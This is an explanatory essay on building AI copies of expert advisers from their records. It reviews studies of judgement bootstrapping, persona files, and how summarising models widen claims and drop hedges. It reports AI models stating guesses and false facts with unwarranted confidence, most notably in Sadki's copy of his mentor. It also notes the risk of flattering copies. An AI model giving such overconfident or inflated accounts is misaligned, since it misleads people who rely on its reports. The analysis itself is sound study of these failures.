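If an equation is as accurate as the expert, it is tempting to conclude that it contains the expert's judgement. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this by replacing the judges' weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each fact, so that good grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. For each of five studies they averaged the accuracy of 10,000 such equations, and they also tried giving every fact the same weight:

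| What the judges predicted | Judges | Their equations | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses under a made-up rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

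Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights overall, and equal weights did better in every study. An equation can therefore outperform a judge even if it takes from the judge only which facts count for and against. Surveys have the same problem, since a copy can score well by predicting the average answer.

Dawes also shows that different priorities can produce similar scores. If two facts are unrelated, a score that gives the first one double weight correlates at 0.80 with a score that gives the second one double weight.

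Suppose the adviser counts a client's cash twice as heavily as its margins, and a colleague does the reverse. Each tells a client to raise prices when its weighted score is above average. They agree about a client with good margins and plenty of cash, but if the client has good margins and almost no cash, the adviser says to wait and the colleague says to raise prices. If margins and cash are unrelated and each follows a bell curve, the two give opposite advice to about one client in five. A copy that had learned the colleague's priorities would therefore still agree with the adviser about the other four. Only its advice to clients who are strong on one measure and weak on the other can show whose judgement it has learned.

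The 0.77 in Goldberg's data leaves the same question open, because he doesn't report how well one clinician's equation predicts another clinician's ratings. If it predicts them nearly as well, most of what the equations captured is common to trained clinicians rather than specific to one.

### What the equations had that recorded sessions lack

The equations worked under conditions that an archive of sessions seldom meets. The most important was that every fact the clinicians saw was on record. They saw 11 numbers for each patient, and Goldberg could give the same 11 numbers to the equations. The adviser's sessions don't meet this condition because they leave out the accounts.

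In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average $C$ was 0.03 in settings where the researchers gave people the relevant facts and 0.13 where people had to find or assess the facts themselves. The difference suggests that people in the second kind of setting were using some facts that the researchers had not recorded. An advisory session is more like the second kind.

The clinicians also rated hundreds of comparable cases on one scale. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per fact to predict new cases better than equal weights do. By that rule, the adviser's hundred sessions would support five or six facts. The sessions are also unusually uniform because every client in this example asks the same question. An adviser's real archive would probably mix questions about prices with others about hiring, leases and family quarrels, leaving far fewer cases of each kind.

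Known outcomes were needed only to measure accuracy. A builder can fit an equation to some of the adviser's decisions and test it on the rest without knowing what happened to the clients.

How a builder records the facts can change the result, even when none are missing. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the equations imitating them classified 72% correctly. Dawes knew of no other published failure of bootstrapping. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios were heavily skewed, and after he rescaled them, 72% of the equations beat the officers they imitated. A builder who adds the adviser's accounts to her sessions would face similar choices, such as whether to enter cash in pounds or in months of expenses.

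In these studies somebody had already decided what to look at, which Dawes regards as the part of the work that experts do best and that an equation can't take over. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors recorded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in an equation.

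This suggests that the adviser could read each set of accounts and score the five or six things she looks for, while an equation fitted to her past decisions weighs the scores. This might well produce steadier advice than she gives alone, but she would still have to read the accounts. The equation also captures none of her caution. Goldberg's clinicians, like survey respondents, had to give an answer every time and could not ask for more information.

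### A file on a famous expert

A persona file is harder to apply than an equation, because a language model has to fit the file's general description to each new case. Kassis used mimeo, a tool made by his own company, K-Dense, to test how well this works.

Given a person's name, the tool collects up to 25 public sources, such as talks, essays and interviews, and writes a file of principles, habits of thought and quotations. It also looks for each quotation in the saved text of its source. In eight logged runs, this check removed 13% of the quotations. When Kassis switched the check off, two of 36 quotations were invented and attributed to living people. With it on, none of the 34 quotations were invented, though one was credited to the wrong source. A match proves only that the words are in the source, not that the expert said them.

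Kassis distinguishes three things a file might give a model. **Knowledge access** means the model can report what the expert has said. A **recognisable persona** means its answers show which expert it is imitating. **Judgement transfer** means it decides as the expert would.

He built mimeo files on four well-known AI researchers (Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean) and gave them to an agent, a program that uses a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, to carry out tasks. For comparison, he also ran the agent with no file, with a one-line persona of about 33 words telling it to approach tasks as the expert would, and with a profile that another model had written from memory. That model had also written the mimeo file, and the two texts were about the same length, so comparing them shows what the sources add to the model's existing idea of the person. In some tests, the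 agent instead received passages found by keyword search in the mimeo file's sources.

Four AI models from four companies scored the answers. Kassis left out Google's models because one of them had written the files. He treated a finding as established only if all the assigned models agreed on it.

### What the file made available

To test knowledge access, Kassis asked 20 questions about statements that each appeared in only one source. The table shows how many answers the main AI grader marked correct. It also shows how many answers attributed a wrong position to the expert, as a range across all four graders.

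| What the agent had | Correct out of 20 | Wrong position out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 8 | 0 |
| One-line persona | 5 | 1–3 |
| Profile written from memory | 9 | 3–4 |
| Keyword search | 17 | 0–1 |
| mimeo file | 20 | 0 |

The other graders gave keyword search 15 or 16, and none gave more than 10 to any condition without sources. The perfect score is weak evidence about mimeo, because Kassis took the questions from the same extracted statements that the tool had used to write the files. As he acknowledges, the answers were almost bound to be there. The results show that the agent could not recall much of this material unaided. The gap between the condensed file and keyword search was only three to five questions out of 20, which could be chance, so it doesn't establish that a condensed file is better than searching the sources.

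In a smaller follow-up with three less famous researchers, the model answered 17 of 18 questions with the mimeo files and six or seven in the conditions without sources. A language model would know even less about a private adviser, perhaps nothing beyond what the builder supplies.

The last column of the table is about caution. When the agent with no file didn't know what an expert had said, it declined to answer, but the two personas without sources sometimes answered anyway. When asked what Kaiming He calls the most important discovery of deep learning, both named residual connections, a technique for training deep networks. In the source, he instead names the discovery that what a deep network learns on one task transfers to others.

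If this pattern is real, telling a model to be someone can make it less likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information about that person's views. The evidence is thin, because the difference between three wrong answers out of 20 and none is not significant. Kassis relies on the agreement of the four graders, which makes a grading mistake less likely but doesn't enlarge the sample, because they all marked the same answers to the same 20 questions.

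### Recognition fades when there is a case to discuss

To test whether the persona was recognisable, Kassis had the agent answer six short requests for advice, such as how to plan a small laboratory's research or choose a PhD topic. The four AI judges then had to say which of the four experts the agent was imitating in each answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Depending on the judge, judges identified the expert in 63% to 92% of answers written with the mimeo file and 71% to 96% of those written with the profile from memory. Using the expert's real work therefore didn't make the imitation easier to recognise than using a model's general impression of the expert.

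Kassis then repeated the six requests with about 7,000 characters of background attached, including measurements, constraints and competing considerations. Recognition fell by 20 points for the one-line persona, 18 for the profile from memory and 23 for the mimeo file. Every judge's score fell for every persona. The judges also read the longer prompt, so part of the drop may come from the extra reading rather than from changes in the answers. On software engineering tasks that came with their own material, the judges identified the expert behind the mimeo file in 25% to 31% of answers, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

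A copy of an adviser may well behave the same way. It could sound very much like her when asked in general whether small firms charge too little, but once a client pastes in a balance sheet, its answer might be mostly about the balance sheet and sound more like any competent adviser's. That could even be an improvement if the facts of the case replaced her catchphrases. But a builder who tests the copy on short general questions would be seeing it where it is easiest to recognise as her.

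### Two tests that every version passed

Kassis tried twice to measure whether judgement transfers. In the first attempt, the agent worked on four engineering tasks in which he had planted 21 problems. One task was a training script of about 120 lines with eight mistakes in it. The agent found 94% to 97% of the problems with or without a file. The result rules out a loss of ten percentage points or more from using the mimeo file on these tasks, but the scores were already so high that no file could have raised them by more than about five points.

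Even with harder problems, this would have been only an indirect test of whether the agent decides as Karpathy would. Finding a mistake in a script shows skill, and another expert with different priorities would presumably find the same mistake. A direct test has to use a task on which competent people disagree.

The second test came closer to measuring whether an expert's decisions carry over. Kassis wrote 16 new scenarios, each calling for a decision based on a principle from one expert's published work. In one, a plain neural network with 100 layers was failing to train, and the agent had to choose between tuning it further and redesigning it with residual connections. To get full marks, the agent had to make the expected choice and give the reasoning behind the principle. Every condition, including the agent with no file, scored between 94% and 100% with every grader.

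This is probably because the experts' principles have become ordinary good practice. Kaiming He's work made residual connections standard, so a model with no information about him recommends them anyway. A question on which nearly all advisers agree would be just as poor a test of a model trained to copy one of them.

The agent had no room to improve in these tests, so they don't show whether a file can transfer judgement. Kassis suggests using decisions on which the expert's documented view differs from the model's default recommendation. For the adviser, those would include clients she would tell to wait when most advisers would tell them to raise prices.

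A file also can't affect a decision unless the model reads it. In the main experiments, the agent had the file from the start. In a smaller trial of 16 runs, it saw only a short description and could choose whether to open the file, as happens in some products. It opened the file in five runs, but never opened Sutton's. A description of Sutton's research views may not look relevant to a code review. Similarly, a copy that has to look up the adviser's principles might not do so when a client's question doesn't obviously concern them.

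### Why the AI judges disagreed about the likeness

The four AI judges also compared 112 pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better reflected the expert's documented principles and way of reasoning. One answer came from the agent with the mimeo file and the other from one of the two personas without sources. Each judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders. A share of 50% means no preference.

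| Judge | Share preferring the mimeo answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | 51% |

Claude and Grok significantly preferred the answers written without sources. The other two judges showed no clear preference, and no judge significantly preferred mimeo. Someone using only Claude as a judge might have concluded that reading an expert's work makes an imitation worse, but with only GPT-5.6 they would have found no effect.

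Kassis suggests that the judges compared each answer with their own memory of the expert. A persona written from a model's memory draws on the same popular image, so it matches their memory well, whereas an accurate detail from an obscure interview can look out of character. This would explain why two judges preferred the answers without sources, but not why the other two didn't, and Kassis has not shown that it is the cause.

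The judges agreed much better when they had a written key to check answers against. All four gave the mimeo file 20 out of 20 on the obscure questions, which had such a key. No key exists for whether an answer sounds like Sutton or whether advice is good. On the short requests for advice, two judges preferred the agent with no file to the agent with the mimeo file by about four to one, while the other two gave mimeo half the votes or slightly more.

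An AI judge would be worse at judging a copy of our adviser, since it has no memory of her to compare it with. Unless the builder gives it some of her real decisions, it can only rate how much the copy sounds like its general model of a business adviser. A copy that had lost everything unusual about her could score very well on that.

Kassis had a commercial reason to find that mimeo works, so his report that judgement transfer remains unproven is more credible than a favourable result would have been. He wrote the tasks and the answer keys. The public release contains the tool and the expert files but not the prompts, keys or results of the experiments, so other researchers would have to build their own tests to check his conclusions. No one who knew all four experts' work did the scoring, so he declines to call the files digital twins.

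### Predicting decisions the model has not seen

The most direct test of a copy's judgement is to hold back some of the source's real decisions and see whether the copy predicts them. Goldberg came close, but he compared his equations' results for new patients with the diagnoses rather than with the clinicians' ratings. Mimeo's scenarios were new, but Kassis inferred the expert's choices from a published principle instead of asking the expert. None of these experiments scored a model on held-out decisions from one adviser's recorded sessions.

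Kassis mentions BehaviorChain, a benchmark that tests whether models can simulate how a particular person behaves. It takes its characters from fiction and biographies because records of real people's behaviour are scarce. In a story, the author usually tells the reader what the character knew. This is useful, but it also makes stories an easier test than the adviser's recordings.

For a real expert, Kassis proposes building the model from interviews or from watching the expert at work, then comparing the model with the expert on later cases. He would compare their choices, which facts each picked out, and when each stopped looking. The last two matter because the model could correctly advise a client to wait but for the wrong reason, or reach the right answer without requesting the accounts.

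With only a hundred sessions, the builder of the adviser's copy could hold back few for testing. If the builder held back the last 20, a copy that always said "raise" would match her in about 14 of them. Matching her in 16 would be weak evidence that a copy had learned something about which clients should wait, because a method that was right 70% of the time would score at least that well by luck in nearly one test out of four.

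## How caution is lost when sessions are condensed into advice

The adviser was firm in all hundred of her sessions about prices, so a builder condensing them could not have dropped any spoken doubt. Suppose that in another recorded session she tells a baker who wants to buy a second oven, "In your case, with six months of cash, I would probably wait." The persona file for her copy later reduces this to "Wait before investing."

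### One remark on its way into a persona file

None of the steps in between has to be careless:

| Stage | Resulting text | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "In your case, with six months of cash, I would probably wait." | A pause before "probably", and her tone of voice |
| Selection | Investment: "With six months of cash, I would probably wait." | The baker, his question and the oven |
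| Summary | "Advises waiting before investing." | The six months of cash, and "probably" |
| Reuse | "Wait before investing." | Any sign that one person once gave this advice to another |

An instruction that doesn't say whom it is for or when it applies seems to apply to everyone, and its wording doesn't show that it once had a condition. When a client with two years of cash asks about opening a new shop, the copy answers "Look, wait," repeating the line from the file in the adviser's manner.

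Keeping the words "six months of cash" would help, but it wouldn't settle what she meant. She may have thought that six months was too little to risk on an oven, or that it was enough to let the baker take his time. On the first reading, a client with two years of cash could go ahead, and on the second that client has even less reason to hurry. The baker probably knew which she meant from the rest of the conversation.

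### How summaries widen a claim

The line in the file applies to more clients than the remark did and is worded more confidently. Researchers have measured these two changes separately, mostly in scientific and medical writing.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied the first change. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without any quantity, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "the operation was safe in these patients" might become "the operation is a safe treatment". Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did:

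| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The paper's headline figure, that the first three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, is the excess over those 20. All three overgeneralised more when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, the newest Claude model they tested, 3.7 Sonnet, generalised in 40 summaries, twice as many as the originals. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), so the test doesn't show that the model preserves scope.

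A text can be shortened without widening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries of 100 full medical articles that experts had written for a medical journal's digest, and these did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

Some of the changes counted are harmless, such as a switch of tense in a finding that still holds. The change most like the adviser's, from describing to recommending, was rare. Given a plain request for a summary, four older models made it in 1.5% to 3% of summaries, and made the reverse change slightly more often. But a tool that writes a persona file prompts a model for principles and decision rules, so it would presumably turn descriptions into instructions far more often than a plain request for a summary does.

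### What happens to "probably"

A summary can widen a claim and still keep its "may" or "suggests". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested what happens to such words when models rewrite single sentences and aren't asked to change the meaning. In one of their examples, a radiology report mentions a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and a small model's paraphrase attributes the finding to the disease without any hedge.

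Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each sentence with its rewrite and decided which sounded more certain. It agreed with the average human judgement better than a typical human rater did, although the raters often disagreed with one another. These are the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies, as percentages of sentences:

| Model | Science news: surer | Science news: less sure | Radiology: surer | Radiology: less sure |
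|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

The first two columns come from rewriting scientific findings as newspaper reports, and the last two from paraphrasing radiology findings. The radiology sentences are the better guide to advice, because radiologists, like the adviser, describe one person's case and often hedge. All three models raised certainty more often than they lowered it in the radiology task, though GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it in the news task.

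Builders may rewrite a session several times, for instance to clean up the transcript, extract the advice and merge it with other sessions. Belem and colleagues had a smaller Claude model repeatedly paraphrase its own output. It had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly grew. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

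The problem looked much smaller when models rewrote whole radiology reports, where 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. But the researchers have not checked their method against human judgements for whole documents.

One remedy is to tell the model to preserve uncertainty. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) includes a prompt for clinical handover summaries that forbids turning hedged statements into definite ones. Belem and colleagues combined a similar instruction with two others, to preserve meaning and to invent nothing. The three instructions together reduced the share of paraphrased scientific findings that changed in certainty from 51% to 40%. The remaining changes were about equally split between increases and decreases, so a builder who compared only the average certainty of the file with that of the transcripts might not notice them.

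The closest medical counterpart to an advisory session is a recorded consultation from which software drafts the clinical note. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares such drafts with the clinicians' final notes to see whether the edits make statements more tentative or more definite. A builder could use this design by having the adviser edit a draft of her own file and logging each hedge, such as "probably", that she restores.

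A file also has to combine sessions in which she gave different advice. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested systems that do something similar when they read many documents and write a report. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower. Depending on the set of questions, an AI judge found material smoothing in 25% to 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% by Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% by Gemini Deep Research. Condensing 70 sessions in which she advised "raise" and 30 in which she advised "wait" into "Tell clients to raise their prices" would be the same kind of smoothing.

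### Why both kinds of error count

*Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model acts on such condensed notes. It uses laboratory notebooks, in which a scientist might write "I am not sure the second read is reliable" and, a few lines later, "this part is invalid, truncate it".

**Uncertainty laundering** means turning a qualified statement into a firm conclusion or instruction, as when someone deletes the second reading because of the first note. **Directive loss** is the reverse error, in which a firm instruction disappears or becomes an opinion, so the invalid data stay in. The adviser's copy would make the first error if it told every client to wait before investing. It would make the second if she had told a client "Do not sign that lease" and it said there were arguments on both sides.

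Suppose that 40 of her remarks are firm and 60 are hedged. A copy that makes every remark firm launders the 60 hedged ones. A builder who counted only laundering would find no errors in a copy that hedges everything, even though it has lost 40 firm instructions and its clients can no longer tell which advice she would have insisted on. Comparing the total number of firm remarks doesn't work either, because a copy that makes 20 hedged remarks firm and hedges 20 firm ones still has 40 firm remarks, half of which should be hedged.

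To prevent both errors, Liu and colleagues label each directive, meaning an instruction or concern that should affect later work, as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion. A directive counts as a fact if its writer stated it without hedging, whether or not it is true. They collected 461 segments: 201 from informal notebooks by two senior researchers, 155 from notebooks published online and 105 from formal protocols. Language models then had to find and label the directives.

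The best F1 score for detecting directives was 0.737 when the prompt included a few worked examples and 0.682 when it didn't. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real directives found. Detecting a directive was easier than also identifying its type and certainty. The best model got all three right in only 52% of the test segments. Most mistakes about certainty confused facts with judgements, the distinction that matters most for caution.

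After labelling, an ordinary program with no language model writes each directive to a file with its label and the original passage. In an audit, the program copied all 149 directives it was given with their labels unchanged. This is evidence that the program copies reliably, but the audit didn't test whether a model would have found those directives or labelled them correctly.

The final experiment used 48 recordings from three laboratory sessions. For each recording, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose whether to keep it whole, flag it for human review, raise the detection threshold, cut it at some point or discard it. In the first two sessions, most recordings needed review. In the third, the notes contained mainly firm statements. The full version of Notes2Skills checked any drastic action against both the notes and the recorded signal. The table shows how often each version chose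 the same action as the experts:

| What guided the agent | Session 1 (17 recordings) | Session 2 (22) | Session 3 (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of actions | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| The same list, with a rule that sends judgements to review | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Full version | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Full version, with directives found by a model | 14 | 15 | 2 |

The flat list led the agent to act on doubtful notes in the first two sessions. A version that added the checks to the flat list flagged every recording in the second and third sessions, so it caught everything that needed review but carried out none of the firm instructions. Of the seven versions in the main comparison, only the full one avoided both failures, although the flat list did slightly better in the third session.

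The flat list already included the certainty labels and the author's hedging words, and the agent still acted too firmly. But its prompt also included an instruction to choose the most severe action when several applied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The result still suggests that writing "probably" in a file won't make a copy more cautious unless something in the system makes the copy act on that word.

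The full version did well only with directives that experts had checked. When a model extracted the directives instead, agreement with the experts fell below chance in the second and third sessions, mainly because the model mistook ordinary remarks for directives. In an adviser's transcripts, a similar mistake would fill the file with remarks she never meant as advice.

Three laboratory sessions are a very small sample, and notebooks differ from conversations because a scientist writing for herself has no reason to be polite. An adviser who says "You might want to call your lawyer today" is probably giving an urgent instruction, but a system that relies on hedging words would classify it as a suggestion.

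### Does fine-tuning change how sure a model sounds?

Instead of condensing the sessions, a builder could fine-tune a model on the full transcripts, including every "probably". But fine-tuning can itself change how confident a model sounds. For example, the small models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its authoritative tone but not its accuracy.

Later stages of training may have a similar effect. Belem and colleagues cite work by Kaitlyn Zhou and co-authors (2024) that compared models at several stages. A preference for confident wording appeared after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer the model, and the raters penalised expressions of uncertainty.

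*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that a form of fine-tuning developed by Eikema and colleagues (2025) made models' hedges better calibrated. So whether fine-tuning improves or worsens hedging seems to depend on what the training rewards. If a builder trains on condensed lines such as "Wait before investing", the model will learn the certainty that the summary added.

None of these experiments trained a model on one adviser's sessions, but they suggest that her copy would start from a model that expresses little caution. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Some of the questions left out a fact needed to answer them. When the models answered these without asking for clarification, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing fact in only 27 of 471 answers.

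A better-calibrated copy would hedge where it is likely to be wrong, but its caution might still not match hers. She might be confident in those cases because she has information the copy lacks, including facts that were never in the recordings. Clients would be safer with the calibrated copy, but a builder should not present its hedges as hers.

### Records that keep conditions attached

Some systems try to prevent these losses through the file format. COLLEAGUE.SKILL, the persona-file tool by Zhou and colleagues, lets a user load its capability track (working methods) or its behaviour track (manner) alone. If the copy's advice seems wrong, the user can check the rules without being distracted by how much the copy sounds like the person it is based on.

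The tool also records information about its sources and keeps a history of corrections. When a user objects that "he would not say that", the tool archives the old version, makes the change and lets the user go back later. A correction to someone's manner has three fields: the scene, the wrong behaviour and the right one. The scene field would preserve the baker and his six months of cash. A correction to working methods replaces or adds a section of text, with no separate field for the situation, so the format protects the context of a tone of voice better than the context of a decision.

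Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can introduce the editor's bias or make disputed evidence look settled, which would be another source of uncertainty laundering. They report figures on public use, such as the number of files in the gallery, but did not measure how closely the files match their sources or whether the files improve anyone's work.

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by a Shanghai company and Tongji University on the company's own platform, goes further in specifying conditions. The platform records each case under six headings: context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. The rules it derives from cases carry prerequisites, exceptions and references to their sources, and its procedures also say when to stop. For a rule $r$ with prerequisites $P_r$ and exceptions $E_r$, the report defines the set of situations to which the rule applies as

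$$D(r) = \{x : P_r(x) \text{ is true and } E_r(x) \text{ is false}\}$$

If $r_s$ is the rule in the source and $r_e$ the rule that the software extracted, then

$$B^+ = D(r_e) \setminus D(r_s), \qquad B^- = D(r_s) \setminus D(r_e)$$

$B^+$ contains the situations that extraction wrongly added, and $B^-$ contains those it wrongly dropped. Both sets should be empty. Suppose the adviser meant that a firm with six months of cash or less should not buy equipment. "Wait before investing" covers all of those firms, but it also adds every firm with more cash. "With exactly six months of cash, wait before buying equipment" adds no firms, but it drops a firm with five months of cash.

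The platform also distinguishes false conditions from unknown ones. When a rule's prerequisites are unknown, the agent can ask about them but may not act on the rule until it has the answer. In one of the report's examples, a mediator's agent that knows only that "insurance exists" must find out what type it is before using the mediator's experience with insurance. In the adviser's copy, the same rule would prompt the request for accounts that is missing from her recordings.

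The company evaluated this design itself, using a language model to score answers to 177 professional questions from 0 to 100. The average was 70.6 for a model with no records, 79.8 for the same model searching the raw records, and 89.6 for the full platform. The full platform also scored higher than raw search on respecting boundaries, at 88.2 against 79.2. But the evaluation did not measure how often extraction added or dropped situations, or compare the answers with what the practitioners would have decided. The improvement could have come from any part of the platform. Human reviewers had verified only 9 of the 818 items in the reported review records, so most of the conditions in those items had passed only automatic checks.

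### Asking the adviser for her reasons

Software can preserve a condition only if somebody stated it. The baker's transcript doesn't show whether six months of cash was too little or enough to make waiting comfortable, so the builder has to ask the adviser. **Cognitive task analysis** is a family of interview methods for finding out what experts notice and how they decide. *KUPAS MASTER* draws on one of them, the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer asks structured questions about a specific past incident to identify the cues and reasoning behind a decision.

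In the baker's case, the interviewer might ask what she had seen in the accounts, what she would have said if he had had three months of cash, or two years' worth, and what would have changed her mind. The interviewer could also ask what she would have done without the accounts, which is especially useful because the answer may recover a part of her caution that no recording contains.

However, people don't always know their own reasons. Goldberg's clinicians believed they combined test scores in complicated ways, but simple weighted sums reproduced much of their judgement. Park and colleagues' interviews also did not improve predictions of choices involving real money, though those interviews covered people's lives in general rather than particular decisions. An interviewer can partly guard against this by describing the baker to the adviser again with different amounts of cash, then comparing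 the adviser's advice with the reasons she gave.

Caution can also be lost through memory. If the baker bought the oven anyway and ran out of money, the adviser may remember having been surer than "probably". The interviewer should therefore ask her about the session before telling her what happened to the baker. *KUPAS MASTER* recommends marking accounts given from memory as retrospective and separating what the practitioner knew at the time from what came out later.

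## Reports from copies of real advisers in use

People now consult copies of real advisers about real decisions. In *Be careful, Karen*, published in August 2026, Reda Sadki describes how he spent three hours building a copy of Karen Watkins from private calls, board minutes, correspondence and messages. Watkins, a scholar of how adults learn at work, chairs his foundation's board and has been his mentor since 2016. Her copy is unusually close to one built from recorded advisory sessions.

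Sadki's copy was an agent that relied on retrieval and written instructions. It searched the foundation's records before each answer and then replied as Watkins. He found it fluent, warm and recognisable.

### Errors in the first answer

Sadki first asked a hard question about the foundation and counted four false statements in the answer. The copy credited a role with authority it doesn't have, said that a meeting had not happened when it had, misread an arrangement, and said that a figure could not be found, although the foundation had recorded it weeks earlier. It also expressed regret over six months of silence between Watkins and Sadki, who had spoken nine hours before, and claimed that a document was still waiting for her signature, although the signed document, dated four weeks earlier, was in its files.

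The copy had searched Sadki's working notes, a task tracker and some strategy documents, but had not opened the folder of meeting records. That folder contained the answers to three of the six questions the copy had set itself. Sadki concludes that none of the four errors was the copy's fault.

The unopened folder explains why the copy lacked the facts, but not why it sounded so sure. The figure was missing from the three places it searched but might have been in a fourth. A careful person in the same position could have said, "I can't see it in the notes or the tracker. Where do you keep it?" The copy lacked caution as well as context, much like the pricing adviser's copy when it says "raise" without having seen any accounts. Retrieval let Sadki look up which folders the copy had opened and find the cause in ten minutes. A fine-tuned copy that guesses at a client's accounts leaves no such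 record.

He then wrote a checklist of what the copy must find before it answers, including what Watkins has said lately, which promises are outstanding and which decision is pending. The copy must cite the file each fact came from and point out any disagreement between files. He also made it read the meeting records before making any claim about decisions. The copy then gave no answer for two turns, because this rule contradicted an older one that let it reuse a recent search.

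Another of his rules is to report when a promised document is missing entirely. That is sensible if the copy has looked everywhere, but if it has missed a folder again, the rule would make it more likely to repeat the mistake it made about the figure.

### Motives inferred from a list of results

Later that evening Sadki asked how he could build better relationships with partners. The copy answered that he led with gifts and never named a price, and gave several partnerships as examples. He replied that its reading of every one was wrong. In one, his contact didn't control a budget, so he would have lost the relationship by pressing for money. Another had stalled for unrelated reasons, and a third was a colleague's responsibility.

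The copy had inferred his intentions from a tracker that recorded only what partners had signed. The same entry could result from timidity about money or from a sound decision to wait, so the copy could not have distinguished the two even with more such entries. The adviser's recordings have the same limitation.

However, the only evidence that the criticism was wrong comes from Sadki, the man it criticised. He doesn't report asking Watkins whether she would have said the same, and a good mentor may notice a pattern that her pupil can explain away case by case. Sadki himself worries that a copy adjusted to please the person it advises will become pleasant and settle nothing. He proposes treating a pattern across several relationships as a question to ask the person, which would work whether or not he was right about the partnerships.

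### What correcting one file did to the scores

Sadki then tested the copy on ten questions, each in a fresh session. The questions included a disclosure of exhaustion, an overdue report, a finance issue and a conflict between friendship and duty. He scored the answers against a list of 31 observable behaviours he had drawn up earlier from a study of how Watkins works. The list groups the behaviours into clusters such as listening and accountability, and each cluster gets a score from 0 to 1.

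The copy failed the question about accountability because it mentioned no outstanding commitments. Sadki first suspected a design fault, then found the cause in a file that listed who owed what to whom. He had filled it in hastily, so every entry was marked as unchecked, and he had instructed the copy not to state unchecked claims as facts. He checked all the entries, corrected two, and ran the question again. The accountability score rose from 0.53 to 0.67 and the listening score from 0.42 to 0.72.

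He concludes from this that a copy given too little evidence looks exactly like one with poor judgement. The change in accountability supports his explanation, because the copy now raised a real commitment without being asked. A builder who saw only the first score might have rewritten instructions that were working as intended.

But Sadki corrected the false entries and marked the whole list as checked at the same time. By his own account, the earlier marks had kept the copy quiet. If he had marked every entry as checked without looking, the copy would presumably have pressed him about commitments just as readily, including the two that were wrong. He could test this by running the question with the original errors and the new marks.

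The rise in the listening score is harder to explain, because it was twice the rise in accountability even though the corrected file was about commitments. Sadki notes that the copy now paraphrased him before advising and picked up something he had mentioned in passing. Both depend mainly on his message, which was the same each time. Perhaps the first answer was taken up with what the copy could not confirm. The rise could also be chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run and he reports only one run before the correction and one after. With 31 behaviours spread over at least three clusters, the average cluster has at most about ten, so a rise of 0.30 may mean only about three more behaviours. Ten runs of each version would show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

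One result may contradict his conclusion. The list of behaviours includes the senior person bringing up her own overdue tasks, which the copy did not do in answer to any of the ten questions. The file listed several of Watkins's overdue tasks under a separate heading. The copy had a reason to leave them out while they were marked as unchecked. But Sadki writes that this item scored zero every time, and if that includes the repeated question, the copy failed to use evidence that it had and was allowed to use.

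The scorecard also measures how Watkins behaves in a conversation, not what she would decide. Sadki built the copy and wrote the scorecard, and Watkins had not yet reviewed the sources, so he calls the copy provisional.

### The approval it refused to write

In one of the ten questions, Sadki asked the copy to draft an email from Watkins to the rest of the board, with her sign-off, saying that she had reviewed a proposal and supported it. He added that she was travelling and would approve anyway. The copy refused in her manner, explaining that the board would be reading an approval she hadn't given. It suggested what he could send in his own name instead.

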